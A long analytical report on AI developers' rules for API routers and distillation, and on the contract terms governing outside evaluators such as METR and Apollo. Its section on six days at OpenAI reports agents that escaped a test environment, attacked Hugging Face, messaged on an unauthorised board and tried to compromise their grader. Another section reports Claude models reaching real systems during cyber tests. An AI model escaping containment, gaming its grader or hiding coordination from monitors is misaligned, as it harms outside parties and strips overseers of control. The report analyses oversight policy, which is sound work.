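The marketplace resellers also matter for distillation, because anyone who can keep customers' prompts may be able to keep the model's answers. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* described grey-market sellers who offer cheap access and can also make money by selling prompts for distillation. Their customers may unknowingly help train a rival model.

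### Would an approval rule stop the distillers?

A proxy that registers thousands of fake accounts is already breaking the rules and won't ask OpenAI for approval, so the approval requirement mainly affects routers that follow the rules. If OpenAI's main worry is the kind of network that Anthropic described, checks on new accounts should help more than requiring OpenRouter to get approval.

Both developers have tightened those checks. OpenAI strengthened its registration controls after the July campaign. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that Anthropic said in April 2026 it would ask some new users for a government identity document and a live selfie. These measures inconvenience customers and probably cost the developers some sales, which suggests that the developers' concern about misuse is sincere. The measures don't explain why OpenAI also wanted to approve routers.

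Approving intermediaries might bring developers two practical benefits. Okta reported that grey-market sellers may run their services on gateway software such as LiteLLM, or buy through OpenRouter, so that they can keep going when a developer closes some of their accounts. A router that has to investigate its customers would be less useful to these sellers. Approval would also make unapproved intermediaries easier to deal with. If OpenAI found an unapproved account serving hundreds of strangers, it could close the account for that reason alone, without having to prove that anyone was distilling its models.

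The misuse explanation also fits OpenAI's exemption for applications. Someone who wants to copy GPT's abilities needs to choose the questions and see the full answers. A router allows this, but a property app that only summarises leases doesn't.

Preventing misuse explains the rules on training less well. OpenAI's business terms already banned customers from using its output to develop competing models in 2023, before the alleged distillation campaigns began. The ban applies even to a US company that copies GPT's safeguards along with its abilities, but not to customers training a model that wouldn't compete with OpenAI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that distillation has many legitimate uses and that OpenAI itself sells tools for it. If lost safeguards were the only concern, OpenAI could instead require anyone who trains on its outputs to add safeguards.

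OpenAI's test is commercial because it depends on whether a model would replace OpenAI's own. The test could also help prevent misuse, since a substitute for GPT is likely to be a powerful general model, and those models most need safeguards. Anthropic requires permission to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, even one that poses no competitive threat.

The timing of OpenAI's approval rule is consistent with both preventing misuse and holding off competition. OpenAI announced the rule three weeks after it disclosed the July campaign, and Infobae presented the campaign as having hastened the change. On 20 November, the day the rule took effect, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out the company's wider defences, which include training its models to resist extraction. But OpenAI had also announced in August that it would stop supplying Cursor, a customer that a rival had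 bought, and routers had been growing quickly all year.

### Why a developer might want fewer routers

To switch to Claude, a company that builds directly on OpenAI's API needs a new account, a new contract and some new code, and it has to test everything again. A router removes most of that work except the testing. If OpenAI raises its prices or Anthropic releases a better model, a company using a router can switch the same day, which puts pressure on both developers to keep prices down.

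Routers have become large enough to matter. Coin Insider, a minor cryptocurrency site, repeated OpenRouter's claim that it handled 70 trillion tokens a month for more than five million users. In September 2026, 一色 found roughly 115 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter's charts, about seven times that rate, so the 70 trillion figure must be out of date.

Estimates of how much money this brings in are less reliable. The personal blog gogoduck912 put OpenRouter's annual recurring revenue at $10 million in October 2025 and $50 million by the first quarter of 2026, without evidence that readers could check. If the higher figure is right and all of it came from OpenRouter's 5.5 percent fee, customers were spending about $900 million a year through the service.

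The blog also reported that OpenRouter was negotiating an investment that would value it at $1.3 billion. Stripe, which processes payments for many software businesses, has since agreed to buy OpenRouter and could offer those businesses a router alongside its existing services. On 16 November OpenRouter also announced that it was running requests for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing openly released models.

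Spending has shifted quickly between the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's share of the money spent on the two companies' models fell from about three-quarters to about half by September 2026. This shift doesn't measure the effect of routers, since a better model or a lower price would also attract customers who buy directly.

The shift also complicates the competition explanation. Easy switching had just helped OpenAI and hurt Anthropic, so Anthropic had the stronger reason to make switching harder. Yet OpenAI began requiring routers to get approval, while Anthropic's new rule targeted unauthorised resale. OpenAI may have been thinking about the next shift, which could go the other way, but if it only wanted to protect its latest gains, it had little reason to object to easy switching.

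Another commercial argument is that routers leave the leading developers with only the hard requests. Suppose a company sends GPT 900 simple requests a day, using 1,000 tokens each, and 100 difficult ones, using 10,000 tokens each. If a router then sends the simple requests to a cheap Chinese model, OpenAI loses 90 percent of the requests and 47 percent of the tokens.

OpenAI would lose revenue in this example, but the requests it kept would still be worth having, because API customers pay by the token and a long, difficult request brings in more than a short one. The argument is stronger for subscriptions, which charge everyone the same monthly fee. A developer makes money on subscribers who ask a few easy questions and may lose money on those who run long jobs all day. If the light users left for cheaper services, the price would have to rise.

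That helps to explain Anthropic's ban on resale through consumer subscriptions. A proxy that shares one subscription among 15 people turns a lightly used account into a very heavily used one. Anthropic could object to that even if it had no rivals and nobody was distilling Claude, because it loses money on the account. Some rules for intermediaries may exist only to make people pay full price.

The hard-requests argument follows from how routers work, and OpenAI's usage policies don't mention it. 一色's figures are consistent with it, since Chinese models dominated OpenRouter's top ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had only about 11 percent of all tokens. But the figures count tokens and don't show how hard the requests were, and they may understate the US developers' position because many of their customers don't need a router.

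A developer also loses some contact with its customers. The router bills them, chooses which models to display and may decide where a request goes if the customer hasn't specified. Over time, customers may see the router as their supplier and GPT as one of many models it offers.

### When a rival owns the customer

Developers have restricted customers linked to competitors at least three times since 2025. None of these customers was a router, but the cases show how developers behave when competition is openly at stake.

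In the spring of 2025 news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a coding assistant similar to Cursor, for about $3 billion. In early June Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct access to several Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for access, and its users were mostly ordinary programmers.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the decision at a technology conference a few days later. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to reserve it for customers it expected to work with for a long time.

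OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, bought the rest of the business. Windsurf then regained access to Claude. Its product and users were largely the same as in June, but OpenAI was no longer about to own it, so it is hard to explain the cut-off as a response to misuse. A capacity shortage might explain part of it, but one severe enough to require cutting off a paying customer in June would have had to ease very quickly.

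The second case was OpenAI, which lost access to Claude in late July 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that ban customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal systems to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety.

OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The two companies therefore disagreed about where testing ends and product development begins. A developer that measures how much better Claude is at fixing bugs can publish the comparison or use the results to decide what to improve in its own model.

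The third case came in August 2026, after SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor. OpenAI didn't need to show that Cursor's users had done anything wrong. It proposed 12 November as the date for ending access, so the announcement alone doesn't establish whether access ended that day.

OpenAI could give a defensible reason for caution. A coding tool passes on the programmer's request, receives the model's answer and often sees whether the programmer accepted it. Its owner could learn from millions of these exchanges where GPT does well and where it fails. That information would be valuable to an owner that also trains models, even if it never trained on GPT's answers. Terms that prohibit such use are hard to enforce, because OpenAI can't see what happens on SpaceXAI's servers.

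Even so, this is a worry about helping a competitor. Anthropic also competes with SpaceXAI, but it decided that keeping Cursor's business was worth the risk. A year earlier, it made the opposite decision about Windsurf, whose prospective owner was OpenAI.

In all three cases, the customer's connection to a rival mattered more than any harm its users might do. That makes it more plausible that OpenAI would use an approval rule in the same way, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI introduced the rule for that purpose, and OpenAI didn't need such a rule to cut off Cursor.

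### Approvals, conditions and prices

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how developers will treat intermediaries:

| | If the aim is to prevent misuse | If the aim is to hold off competition |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets approval | Any router that can identify and remove abusers, whichever rivals' models it also sells | Routers that bring in the most business; those that steer customers to rivals wait or fail |
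| Conditions | Identity checks, record-keeping and investigation | Limits on switching automatically to rivals or on promoting their models |
| Price | The same as for similar direct customers, perhaps with an added charge for checks | Higher than direct customers pay, so that routers struggle to compete |
| A rival buys the intermediary | Access continues if the safeguards do | Access ends |

The first prediction is the easiest to test in principle. OpenRouter sells hundreds of competing models, but it has a record of its customers' payments and has shown it will remove providers. If OpenAI approved OpenRouter and refused b.ai, which accepts anonymous payments, that would support the misuse explanation. If OpenAI refused OpenRouter but approved a router that had weak checks and mostly sold GPT, competition would be the better explanation. OpenAI's usage policies name no approved or refused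 intermediary, so outsiders can't yet make the comparison.

Even a list of approvals might not reveal OpenAI's motive. A large router can afford a compliance team, whereas a two-person business may not be able to check its users at all. OpenAI could refuse the small business purely to prevent misuse and still leave the market with fewer routers.

The published conditions all concern safeguards and enforcement, which favours the misuse explanation. A developer trying to weaken routers would want conditions such as dropping Claude or listing GPT first, and OpenAI hasn't publicly asked approved routers for either. Private agreements could still include such conditions.

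The duty to investigate could also serve a commercial purpose. To trace misuse, a router has to know who its customers are and what they asked. If it passed this information to OpenAI in full, OpenAI would learn which businesses use its competitors' models and could offer them a discount. A rule designed only to prevent misuse would limit the router to reporting suspected violations and bar OpenAI's sales staff from seeing the reports. OpenAI's usage policies contain no such limits.

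Price is the least visible way to restrict intermediaries. Suppose OpenAI gave a 10 percent discount to a direct customer whose monthly usage costs $100,000 at list price, but charged routers the full price. The customer would pay $90,000 by buying directly, or $105,500 through a router that adds a 5.5 percent fee. Few large customers would pay an extra $15,500 a month to switch between models more easily. OpenAI could approve every router that applied and still make them unattractive to its biggest customers.

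A price difference wouldn't prove that OpenAI was trying to hold off competition either. Sellers often give discounts to customers who promise to buy a certain amount, and a router's customers make no such promise. A better test would compare the prices paid by a router and a direct customer that buy the same amount on the same terms. These prices normally appear in private contracts, and OpenAI's usage policies don't cover them.

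The cases involving changes of ownership favour the competition explanation. Anthropic cut off Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it and restored access when the purchase failed, and OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access because of who had bought it. Anthropic's rule on ownership from unsupported regions is harder to classify. Anthropic cites legal and security risks, which the distillation campaigns make credible, but the rule also excludes the parent companies of some of its strongest Chinese competitors. Anthropic also loses sales to excluded companies that don't develop AI models, which is some evidence that holding off rivals isn't its only aim.

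## What may evaluators working under contract see and publish?

Evaluators under contract can learn things that developers don't tell customers, such as how an unreleased model misbehaved in training. In return, the developer gets some control over what the evaluator publishes. In early October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated with evaluators over how much control developers should have. The terms that have come out since vary widely, even within one company.

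### From scope to publication

A contract first sets the scope, or the question the evaluator will investigate. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as tests that confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about a model's abilities and safeguards.

The scope of a review can be narrow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one part of a document in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". A narrow review can be accurate and still miss the worst problem. For example, an evaluator who only tests whether a model will help someone make a weapon won't learn whether it cheats on its tests.

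Anthropic has given METR far more access than a customer gets. In the autumn of 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the full text, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned a later risk report, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic chose which documents to hand over, so the reviews depended on its candour.

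Confidentiality clauses limit what evaluators may do with what they learn. METR (2026) sorts such information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, partly to limit how many of its own staff know the most sensitive material. Developers have reason to worry about theft as well as leaks by staff. In August 2026, METR disclosed on its *Updates* page that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believed that they had reached nothing sensitive.

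The developer usually reads a draft before publication and can correct mistakes, ask for clearer wording and mark passages it considers confidential. These requests may improve a report or soften it, and readers can rarely tell which. METR gave readers a way to check in May 2026, when it published both an original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). The updated version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

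Readers lose little when a report redacts a confidential detail such as a customer's name, but if it redacts the test results behind a conclusion, they have only the evaluator's word for it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it judged Anthropic's redactions partly by their scope and by whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

The last term determines who decides whether the report is published. A developer with a veto can block a report because it dislikes the conclusion, while one that can only redact must allow the conclusion to be published, though perhaps without the supporting evidence.

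OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the weaker kind of control earlier in the year. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and let the companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but they "had no editorial control" over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

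### The negotiations of October 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, organisations such as METR would get continuing, employee-like access, check that the company follows its safety rules, report incidents as they happen and judge the models for themselves. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

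Days later, OpenAI endorsed editorial independence, saying that assessors should control their findings while developers could still protect sensitive information. It added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person.

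Developers already use contracts like the one Reuters saw, which required the company's consent before an evaluator could publish confidential information. Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, wrongly says the contract permitted publication without consent. Consent requirements are common in the technology industry, but in AI evaluation the information a developer most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be the same information that shows whether the model is dangerous. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

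The negotiators discussed two measures to stop evaluators from carrying one developer's secrets to another. Company employees might observe embedded evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer might be barred from working at another at the same time.

An observer could stop someone from copying files, but employees might speak less freely in front of a colleague. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be impossible with an observer present.

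The second measure would only slightly inconvenience evaluators if it barred individual researchers from working at two companies at once. If it barred whole organisations, a small group like METR would have to pick a single developer, and nobody could compare the two companies from the inside. METR has since signed up to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on whole organisations seems not to have prevailed, at least for METR.

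Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

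In their replies, neither company denied what the sources said about 5 October. Anthropic objected to the description of "all" its discussions, so the description may still fit some of them, and OpenAI described what it was seeking at the time Reuters asked. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters didn't say whether they worked for evaluators, who would have had an interest in publicity.

Some later disclosures by named people support the general picture. On 20 October Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had held the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new terms, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Published reviews can't show how often developers use their veto, because readers never see the vetoed ones.

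Amodei's September statement is hard to reconcile with a right to approve new evaluators' reports, since approval is a form of editorial control. It is easier to reconcile with redaction, because he promised freedom to publish "key findings", and a company could keep that promise while removing most of the evidence behind them. OpenAI's statement allowed for redaction from the start.

### Six days at OpenAI

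The clearest account of these pressures comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped OpenAI's closed test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that outsiders could not test for themselves.

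The investigators needed transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did, to work out why the agents behaved this way. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work grew to six days over three visits after they noticed gaps in the data and told the company. They received a more complete set only on the last visit, Reuters reported.

If the team had kept to the original two days, it would have written its report from incomplete records. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that OpenAI withheld the transcripts on purpose, and a company responding to a serious incident may not know what it has. But the investigators noticed that data was missing only because they knew enough to spot the gap, and they could get the data only because OpenAI agreed to more visits. A fixed number of days in the contract would have let OpenAI decide whether the investigation could finish.

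OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. The word "else" leaves open how much the redacted or edited material mattered.

Edits of emphasis and tone are harder to assess than redactions, because a black bar shows readers that a passage is missing. A reader can't tell that a finding was moved from the first paragraph to page 30, or that "serious" was changed to "notable". Such edits remove no facts but could alter what a journalist or regulator concludes from the report.

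METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were shaped by a worry that too damaging a report might discourage other developers from inviting outside evaluators in after their own serious incidents. No contract clause required them to consider this, and a promise of editorial independence would not have removed the worry. They deserve credit for disclosing it, since outsiders could not have found it out.

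### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced new terms. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
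- Evaluators in the third tier have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the second.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the system. Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

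Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and safety practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* includes customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among these. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

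METR's staff can't see customer data, privileged information or model architecture. Customer data has little bearing on most safety questions. Architecture may matter more, because it can affect whether a model reasons in text that a monitor can read. If Anthropic changed the architecture, METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

METR had also asked for timely publication, but Reuters' account of the terms mentions no deadline for Anthropic to finish its redactions. A finding published six months late may concern a model that is no longer in use.

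SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, belongs to the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. The work is to include model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". In October Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited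 access and publication rights.

The tiers put the least-known evaluators under the tightest control. Anthropic has a practical reason for this, since a newcomer may misread an internal test or fail to recognise a trade secret. But a new evaluator also has no public record and the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic, which decides whether it moves up a tier.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

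On 5 November METR published the results of its largest study of Anthropic so far, which examined how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research and development (R&D). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees.

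Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the embedded terms covered only narrow categories. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

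METR could still publish a good deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could also give codenames for three unreleased models from 2026 and the months their training finished, and report that employees using the most capable internal model thought they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That last figure came from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence of their actual productivity.

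METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems). Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, noted that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. Readers can therefore examine the trend in the scores, but they have to trust METR about its cause and how long it might last, which matter more for predicting what happens next.

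McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

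The roadmap argument is serious. If the evidence included a method for getting more research out of AI agents, publishing it would help every developer that read it, including careless ones. But outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for this reason and which it removed to protect its business, because keeping the same secret can serve both purposes. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

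Before the report appeared, Cotra (2026), writing from within METR but in a personal capacity, argued for publishing the evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra wrote that the science of losing control of AI is still too young for auditors simply to certify that a company is safe. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may have taught a model to do well on the tests. Auditors in a mature field can apply an agreed method and report pass or fail, but experts who still disagree about the method need to see the evidence so they can debate it.

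Her argument applies to the 80 percent figure, which depended on judgement. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain. Another evaluator with the same access could test METR's reading without publishing any secrets, though readers would still have to trust the evaluators.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. This finding bears on whether Anthropic applied its own safety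 policy correctly, and METR published it on its website under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, calling them the first phase of its embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted its promise of access, "based on what each evaluation needs", to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from partway through training. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

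Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

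Apollo has published the most detailed terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

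Apollo also agreed not to publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by employees who don't know the facts. It also means an employee can't get a problem into the report just by revealing it, and if OpenAI does attest to the problem, managers may well work out who talked.

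METR's assessment is narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment (behaviour that goes against what the developer intends). METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader test of the company's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

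thezvi welcomed the four choices but argued that the programme falls short of the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. The pilots are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Amodei had treated as a central purpose of embedding. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all when Altman had already made his promise. Balesni has a dispute with OpenAI, but his account agrees with the limits that OpenAI set out itself.

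Apollo's new terms allow more transparency than those METR and Redwood accepted for their summer pilot. METR and Redwood had expected future terms to be more transparent. Reuters reported that in the pilot they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions to their summary. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's claim in October that evaluators can disclose major redactions as standard practice, although the pilot may have been an exception.

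The main publication terms compare as follows:

| Work | Developer's power over the report | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of four developers, early 2026 | Approves the release of non-public evidence | States whether redactions mattered |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Redacts sensitive information from a broad summary | Cannot independently disclose redactions |
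| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic, October 2026 | Can veto the review or redact any part | Disclosed the veto right and that Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's R&D assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redacts any non-public information | Discloses redactions and whether findings depend on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Redacts narrow categories; no veto | Can dispute redactions publicly |
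| New evaluators at Anthropic | Comments on and approves reports | Not stated in public |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Redacts confidential information, including evidence | Explains how redactions and refused attestations affect conclusions |

### When the testing itself went wrong

A developer can also stop an evaluation altogether. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. AINauten's *Anthropic says three Claude models reached real-world systems during cyber tests* reported that the company had searched more than 141,000 test runs for such cases.

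Cybersecurity evaluators sometimes work with versions of a model that have fewer safeguards than the public one, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every request. If the test environment is connected to the outside world, a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused some of its own tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

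The evaluations have since resumed with new requirements for outside organisations that run high-risk tests. Kelly, whose company Waxell sells monitoring software for AI agents, described two of the practices Anthropic now asks for. Before each run, evaluators write down what the model is allowed to do. A monitoring system then compares the model's actions and network activity with that scope, and if the model goes beyond it, the system alerts a person and ends the exercise.

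These requirements address the cause of the pause much more directly than OpenAI's approval rule for routers addresses distillation through fake accounts. They restrict how evaluators test but not what they may conclude. Ending a run at the first violation protects outsiders, but the evaluator then has to use a sealed environment to find out what the model would have done next. While the suspension lasted, outside evaluators could not test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's unreleased models, whatever their contracts allowed them to publish.

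### One unfavourable finding under three sets of terms

Suppose a developer publicly claims to monitor everything its AI agents do. An evaluator stages 40 violations, and the monitor misses 12. According to an internal document, the monitor skips very long sessions to save money. An engineer says in an interview that managers have known about this since April. The evaluator concludes that the public claim is false.

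In the first case, the developer is Anthropic and the evaluator is one it knows well and has embedded, as it has METR. Anthropic can comment on the draft but can't block it, and the evaluator publishes the test result and conclusion as it wrote them. The document describes a cost-saving choice in a monitoring system, which is not customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so Anthropic would struggle to fit it into the published categories of information it may redact. If Anthropic removed it anyway, the evaluator could tell readers that an explanation for the gap had been removed and say that it disagreed with Anthropic's decision.

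The accounts of Anthropic's terms mention no special rule for interviews, so the evaluator could probably publish the engineer's remark too. It might still leave the remark out to protect the engineer, or look for an April message that proves the same point. It would also have a good reason to wait until the gap is fixed before publishing, since an agent or an attacker could exploit it. METR and Redwood faced this issue with OpenAI, which told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published.

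A new evaluator at Anthropic that found the same 12 failures would be in a much weaker position, because it would have to submit its report for approval. Anthropic might approve the report unchanged, and would have some reason to if it wants its evaluators to look credible. It might instead ask the evaluator to describe the result as a limitation of long sessions and drop the sentence about the public claim. If the evaluator refused, Anthropic could withhold approval, and the public would learn nothing. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether the evaluator could then reveal that it wrote a report and failed to get approval. Allowing this would give Anthropic a much stronger reason not to block reports.

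Apollo's terms with OpenAI don't let OpenAI ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, so Apollo could still publish its conclusion. It might not be able to publish the explanation, because OpenAI could call an internal document confidential and have the passage that relies on it removed. Apollo would then tell readers that it had seen evidence it could not show them. For example, Apollo might report that a monitor missed 12 of 40 staged violations and that it knows why, but that OpenAI asked it not to explain.

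OpenAI would have to formally attest to the engineer's remark. If it did, Apollo could report that managers had known since April. If it declined, Apollo could publish the refusal, which many readers would take as a hint, or search the records it can access for independent proof. Without proof, Apollo could show that the monitor failed but not that anyone knew.

The outcome could also differ between evaluators working with OpenAI. thezvi reported that Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models. If the agents in the 40 tests ran on such a model, Transluce could tell OpenAI about the 12 failures but could not publish them.

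## What can researchers test without a contract?

Without a contract, academics, journalists and benchmark firms (companies that compare models on standard sets of questions) test models through ordinary customer accounts, which limits what they can learn. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an outsider often can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a request, and that a developer may change or retire a model partway through a study.

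### What the terms allow

In its usage policies, OpenAI lets customers use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking" but bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Testing GPT on algebra is clearly fine. Testing whether it will help someone make a nerve agent is safety testing, which probably breaks the rule if OpenAI didn't ask for it. OpenAI already had the ban on unsolicited testing in its policy a year before the October 2026 changes.

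OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* is much more welcoming. In it, the company says outsiders should be able to evaluate its models, including their safety problems, and asks researchers to report any flaws they find. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, both policies are part of the contract, and neither takes priority over the other. A researcher could fairly argue that OpenAI tolerates good-faith safety work, but would be relying on OpenAI to agree.

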